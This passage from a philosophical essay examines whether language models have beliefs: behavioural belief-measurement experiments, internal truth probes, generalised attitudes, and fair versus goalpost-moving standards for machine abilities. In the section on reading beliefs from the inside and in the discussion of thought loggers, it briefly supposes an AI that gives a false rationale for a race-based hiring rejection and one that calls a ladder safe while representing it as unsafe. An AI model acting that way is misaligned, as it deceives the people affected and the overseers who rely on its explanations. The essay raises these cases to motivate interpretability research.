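To measure this, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models three tasks with 500 cases each. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had produced the higher average result.

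Each model answered sixteen questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of the thirteen let the model choose the standard for deciding. The others stated the standard as a probability threshold, as a bet, or as how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Someone who wants the best average result should make the same decision under a threshold of 20%, a bet that wins four points or loses one, and a rule that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

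Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, links all its answers about a case. The probabilities it states should scatter around z. For decisions with a stated standard, one version of their formula amounts to:

odds of saying yes = c × (odds at z ÷ odds at the threshold)ᵇ

Here c allows for a general leaning towards yes or no, and b measures how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold, so a larger b means the model comes closer to applying the threshold strictly. Suppose c is 1 and the threshold is 20%. A model with a 10% degree of belief that the patient is ill will say yes 31% of the time if b is 1, but only 4% of the time if b is 4. With a 30% degree of belief, it will say yes 63% of the time if b is 1 and 90% of the time if b is 4.

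After fitting the formulas to some of the cases, the researchers inferred z for new cases from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also predicted the likelihood answers from the decisions. When a highly capable model had answered two cases differently, the predictions put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. Scores were much lower for less capable models and broadly followed general capability. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

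In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two kinds of case and two ways of stating the standard, then predicted decisions about the third kind of case with the standard stated in the third way. The best models' decisions remained highly predictable, but the weaker models' decisions became much less so. Weaker models also often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, though the strongest models showed little of this difference. For the best models, the single probability they stated as a number had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Models can evidently report how likely they think something is much more accurately than Claude 3.5 Haiku reported how it did a sum.

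It is less clear whose belief z is. Two of the models wrote out their reasoning about a case five times and gave five probabilities after each version. About half the variation in those probabilities depended on which version of the reasoning preceded them. This somewhat supports the idea that beliefs belong partly to a conversation, not only to the model.

For an interpretationist, results like these are close to what belief consists in, at least for yes-or-no questions. The design also avoids the umbrella problem, because the instructions fix what the model should aim at, so its decisions reveal how likely it thinks something is. But the experiment gives little evidence about whether the model wants anything. Interpreting the results also requires assuming roughly how a rational agent's beliefs and choices fit together because, as Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, any behaviour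 would otherwise fit some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs.

A representationalist will treat the results as evidence of belief at most. A spreadsheet could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease and apply whatever threshold the user types in. One number would predict all its answers perfectly, yet few people besides McCarthy would say that it believes the patient is ill. But the spreadsheet can't play Werewolf, while the best models stayed predictable from one subject to another. People who think the experiment favours belief are probably impressed by that range as well as the consistency, and they should say how much range belief requires.

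Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. If engineers redefined "belief" as the number that best predicts a model's answers, they would be replacing the concept, as Carnap recommended, and the experiment would show that the replacement was fruitful. An interpretationist could apply the word to the same models and insist that it had always meant this. The engineers and the interpretationist could not settle which of them was right by making more predictions of the same kind.

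### Reading beliefs from the inside

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for beliefs inside the model. One reason is that economists measure people's confidence by paying them for good forecasts, but a model can't collect the money and may not be motivated by it. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models answered imaginary bets consistently anyway, which weakens this reason. It doesn't affect a second reason, which is that an employer would want to know if a model interviewing job applicants had rejected someone because of her race while giving a respectable explanation.

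They look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that the model uses in working out what to write. Such a state can meet four requirements to a greater or lesser extent:

- Accuracy: it mostly marks true sentences as true.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together, so that it does not mark both a sentence and its denial as true.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
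- Use: the model relies on it, so that altering it changes what the model does.

Several teams had trained probes to tell from a model's activity whether a sentence was true, and some concluded that models distinguish truth from falsehood internally. Herrmann and Levinstein replied that these probes had failed because they did not look for the right thing. Mendozza and Søgaard later tested probes against the four requirements in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026). In large models, they found strong accuracy, and changing the activity along the direction a probe had identified reliably affected the models' behaviour. Training the probes on varied material gave consistent results across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

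Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment that illustrates partial coherence. In 2022, researchers found where the model GPT-J stored the Eiffel Tower's location and changed it from Paris to Rome. The altered model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower's name. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would normally get both right. Since the four requirements come in degrees, we can call the altered state partly belief-like without deciding whether it is a belief.

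Accuracy is an awkward requirement for belief, because people believe many false things. Researchers usually train a truth probe on sentences they have labelled correctly. A probe that tracked the model's beliefs would therefore look inaccurate wherever the model was wrong, and one that tracked the truth would miss those false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein can reply that only most beliefs need to be true. Smolin and Wilder's method doesn't require even that, because a model that overestimated every patient's risk could still answer consistently.

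Herrmann and Levinstein also want the state to be useful to researchers, so a state that functioned as a belief but that nobody could interpret would not fully qualify. This is a sensible condition for measuring beliefs but would be an odd one for having them, because people had beliefs long before anyone could scan a brain.

### Attitudes without a mind

Chalmers proposes a way to avoid much of this dispute. Philosophers call belief and desire propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as that it is raining. His generalised propositional attitudes also represent the world as some way, or aim to make it so, but they don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. He hopes researchers will build "thought loggers" that list such states as a system works. A log might record the goal of winning a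 game of chess, then 80% confidence that a certain move will win, and then the move.

This keeps what a hospital or an engineer mostly needs. Smolin and Wilder's z could already serve as a generalised attitude, and people can use it to predict a model's decisions without agreeing on whether models have minds. The modest inflationists' F-beliefs are similar, except that the inflationists count them as mental.

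The broader the notion of belief, however, the less we learn about any one system by applying it. If thermostats have generalised beliefs, learning that a model has them tells us little until we know which ones it has and how they work together. We also use the ordinary notion of belief when we blame people. Someone who says that a ladder is safe while believing that it isn't is usually lying. If a log showed that a model represented the ladder as unsafe while writing that it was safe, the model's developer would know that there was something to fix, but it would still be an open question whether the model had lied in the sense in which we blame people for lying.

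Desire raises a similar problem. On one popular theory of wellbeing, someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if language agents have desires, this theory implies that things can go well or badly for them. If generalised desires were enough, the same argument would imply that things go badly for a thermostat in a cold room, which hardly anyone would accept. Chalmers treats the search for genuine beliefs and desires in AI systems as a separate project. Researchers who use his broader notion to avoid arguing about minds would have to take up that project before saying that an agent had been wronged.

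## Fair revision and moved goalposts

People can have good reasons to change a standard after seeing a result, but both sides of the debate about AI accuse each other of moving the goalposts when they do. For example, critics may say that philosophers who attribute a sort of belief to thermostats have lowered the standard so that machines can meet it, and that those who require conscious experience for belief have raised it to keep machines out.

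Chen and colleagues, who argue that AI already has human-level intelligence, accuse sceptics of a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". *The AGI Mirage* (2026), which quotes the phrase, partly agrees. It credits sceptics with some correct predictions, such as a 2021 warning that models would write fluently without grounding in fact. But it argues that sceptics are wrong if they dismiss each new ability as "not real intelligence" without specifying what would count.

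In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the opposite complaint about Chen and colleagues. They say that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that enthusiasts have weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do much of the work people are paid for. Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* also objects to a redefinition, but says AGI used to mean equivalence with human minds, and quotes a definition that includes self-aware consciousness. These critics agree that the meaning of AGI has changed, but not on what it originally was.

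### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess. He noted that people generally thought skilful play required thinking, so a good chess machine would force us either to admit that machines might think or to "further restrict our concept of thinking". In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might even say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

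In 1996, Garry Kasparov lost a game to an early version of IBM's Deep Blue. Hofstadter then said he used to think that chess required thought but now realised it didn't, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't talk about poetry. Kasparov later wrote that it was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is.

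Hofstadter wrongly predicted what sort of chess program would win. He could give up the belief that skilful chess requires thinking and still keep the same concept of thinking. Shannon left out this option, which may seem like the restriction of the concept that he did foresee.

Hofstadter still needed a reason to deny that Deep Blue was thinking. A good one is that he had expected a winning program to have general intelligence, and what made Deep Blue good at chess didn't help it with anything else. Its searching through positions isn't obviously a sufficient reason, since grandmasters also look ahead. Someone who had said in 1990 that beating the champion would prove a machine intelligent, whatever else it could do, couldn't give the first reason without changing their standard.

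In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell wonders whether AI's successes in mathematics will be like Deep Blue's victory, which didn't necessarily lead to progress in other fields. But the reason for discounting Deep Blue applies less easily to language models, which can do mathematics, write letters and discuss poetry.

Chess also illustrates the opposite complaint. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* objects that game-playing systems have led people to redefine "play" as making permissible moves in search of victory. A girl who plays chess with her grandfather is usually doing more than that. Deep Blue played chess in the narrow sense, but its victory is no reason to think that this sense fully describes what she is doing.

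### Three kinds of change

When people change a standard after seeing a result, they may be doing any of these things:

- Giving up a bad test: they are still looking for the same ability but no longer trust the test to detect it, as happened with chess.
- Making an unstated condition explicit: they already relied on the condition but had no reason to mention it.
- Adding a condition to keep a verdict: they would not have asked for it if the machine had failed.

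Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had shown that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been using slight changes of expression to judge when to stop. Pfungst wasn't moving the goalposts, even though probably nobody had said beforehand that Hans must answer without such help. We wouldn't credit a pupil with arithmetic either if she read the answers off her teacher's face. The researchers who took the passages out of reading tests similarly made explicit the condition that a reader must get the answers from the passage.

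A critic might say that a model can't reason because it has never proved anything new. When the model proves a new theorem, he says that real reasoners choose their own problems. He probably wouldn't apply that requirement to a student who had proved a theorem her supervisor suggested.

People can also have good reasons to lower a standard. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) describes how researchers once judged translation programs by how far they fell short of 100% accuracy, because a mistranslation could cause a political crisis. Later they in effect measured how far the programs had risen above 0%, because someone reading a foreign web page is happy with a rough idea of what it says. The lower standard suits that purpose, but it would be unfair to use it to claim that machines translate as well as diplomatic interpreters.

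### Rules for changing a standard

Four rules could help distinguish fair changes from unfair ones: state the condition before the test, apply it equally to humans, give a reason for it that doesn't depend on the verdict, and say what result would satisfy it.

Stating a condition early prevents people from fitting it to the result. But Pfungst's condition was fair although he stated it late, and Hofstadter's early prediction was wrong. If Waismann was right about open texture, nobody can state every condition in advance. A late condition is a reason for suspicion, and one way to address that suspicion is to try the condition on systems nobody has tested yet.

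Requiring people and models to meet the same conditions would have ruled out the critic's demand that reasoners choose their own problems. It wouldn't rule out the claim that only living things can reason, because every human is alive. Applying the same condition to people and models may also require different tests. As Mitchell points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, exams for people assume that candidates have not memorised large parts of the internet. An examiner may therefore give a model new questions while giving pupils last year's paper.

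It is harder to tell when a reason depends on the verdict. People can usually think of a respectable reason afterwards, and a bad motive doesn't make a reason bad. A verdict can also be good evidence against a definition. Block rejected a behavioural definition of intelligence because it counted his look-up machine as intelligent. He could rely on that verdict because most readers agree that the machine isn't intelligent before they have a theory to defend. Readers don't agree about current language models, so neither side can assume its verdict on them when arguing for a definition.

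Saying what result would satisfy a condition keeps people from raising the requirement each time a machine succeeds. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted early AI proofs of problems posed by Erdős, partly because some had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. This implies that a proof on a famous problem should count for more, and AI has since settled one by disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The researchers can't dismiss that problem as obscure, but they can still deny that models have general intelligence, because they also require persistent goals and reliability in unfamiliar conditions.

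Boghossian's condition for inference breaks this rule, since no test score would show that a model is responsible for its reasoning. But his reason for it came from the theory of knowledge, not from a wish to exclude language models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against definitions that include what a system is made of. If an ability requires living cells by definition, a model made of silicon lacks it as a matter of logic. Someone who accepts such a definition may be right about what the word means, but shouldn't cite a model's wrong answers as support for the definition.

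### Comparing people and machines fairly

People can easily apply a condition unequally to humans and models without noticing, because they often misjudge how humans perform. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of defining an ability by the human version and then exaggerating how good humans are at it.

One of Buckner's examples is the complaint that neural networks need far more training examples than people do. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, has 14 million labelled pictures in more than 20,000 categories, or fewer than 700 per category. People might count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as a single example. But if human vision takes in about ten images a second, the infant gets some 6,000 views of the toy, and her brain may replay them during sleep. Buckner thinks a fair count could reach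 tens of thousands. That may be too high, since successive views are nearly identical, but networks can also learn from successive frames of a video.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes his idea of a fair comparison from research on infants and animals. Infants drop their toys, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. This suggests that they know things fall and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

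In a 2019 experiment that Buckner describes, Zhou and Firestone made a similar allowance for image classifiers, which give confident labels to some meaningless patterns. A classifier has to choose a label from its list, whereas a person can say that the picture shows nothing. When people also had to choose from a list, they predicted the machine's labels with high accuracy, so the classifiers' answers were less alien than they had seemed.

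Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways of being unfair to language models. One is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability. In one study, people did better than models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better. The other is to assume that a model lacks an ability because its method differs from ours. If a model has a general method for adding numbers, it can add, even if people do it differently. Edge's *Don’t Be A Chauvinist About Thinking* notes that comparative psychologists had already gained from abandoning "thinking like I do" as the standard for animals.

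Defenders of models can misuse the distinction between performance and competence, because almost any failure could have a cause other than a lack of competence. For example, some GPT models did well on problems such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, people did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Defenders replied that the new problems require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models were bad at. If they are right, a model with a tool for counting should do much better, and they should say before the test what they would conclude if it didn't.

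### Fluent text

The opposite mistake is to read human abilities into whatever looks or sounds human. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all apparently smiling. The baby is probably happy, but the monkey's expression means terror, and the robot is running a program. Fluent writing can mislead in the same way. Mitchell told Quanta that a model may write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked about it.

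Her group's study of visual puzzles shows how accuracy scores can hide such differences. Each puzzle gave examples of one coloured grid changing into another, and the solver had to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the colours as digits. When they produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. On one puzzle, Gemini stated a rule about the digits, which people never saw. The scores alone therefore overstated how often the models had found the same pattern as people. When the models received pictures instead, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong, for example by misjudging its size, so the scores understated how often they had found the rule.

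### Finding other words

Some writers would rather restrict the use of words like "understand" than keep arguing about what understanding requires. In 2019, the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina urged AI researchers to apply rich psychological terms with care. Millière and Buckner, who cite them, take this to mean specifying which sense of a word such as "reasoning" one has in mind.

In "Talking About Large Language Models", the AI researcher Murray Shanahan went further and advised people to keep reminding themselves how the models work. When we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, he wrote, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He accepted "knows" and "believes" as convenient shorthand but worried that they mislead people. His reminder is useful to anyone inclined to trust a fluent answer, but treating it as a complete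 account of what a trained model does would be an example of the redescription fallacy.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) recommends describing in functional terms what models can do. Two publishers state in their policies that generative AI cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin would have them ask which tasks they mean and how reliably a particular system performs them. An editor could use the answers to decide whether to let a model check references, without first deciding whether it thinks.

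In 2026, Mitchell suggested that there may be no single notion of "real understanding". A system can understand in one respect and not in another, like the model that writes a story but can't answer questions about it. Deep understanding might consist in having many of these abilities together. She also thinks the name "artificial intelligence" encourages people to treat a model as an individual mind and to give it IQ tests. Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing". Some scholars compare the models to libraries and printing presses, which give people access to what others have written. That comparison fits a model that summarises an encyclopaedia better than one that proves a new theorem.

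In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) keep the word "intelligence" but distinguish "familiar intelligence" from "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways we wouldn't expect from people. If a model's intelligence is strange, a hospital can't safely infer from its ability to diagnose rare diseases that it can also add up a bill.

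But new terms may lose explanations that the old ones gave. Suppose a model advises a patient to check her blood sugar and avoid a certain drink, and a nurse says the model believes the patient has diabetes. This explains both pieces of advice, and it suggests that the model will withdraw them if the nurse tells it that the diabetes record belongs to someone else. "It processed complex information" explains neither, because it would be just as true if the model had given different advice.

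Researchers could keep the explanation by using Chalmers's generalised attitudes and saying that the model "represents the patient as diabetic". This works if the new phrase supports the same predictions, but they would still have to say what counts as representing her that way. If the model kept warning her about sugar after the nurse corrected the record, they would have to decide whether it still represented her as diabetic or was only repeating its earlier advice.
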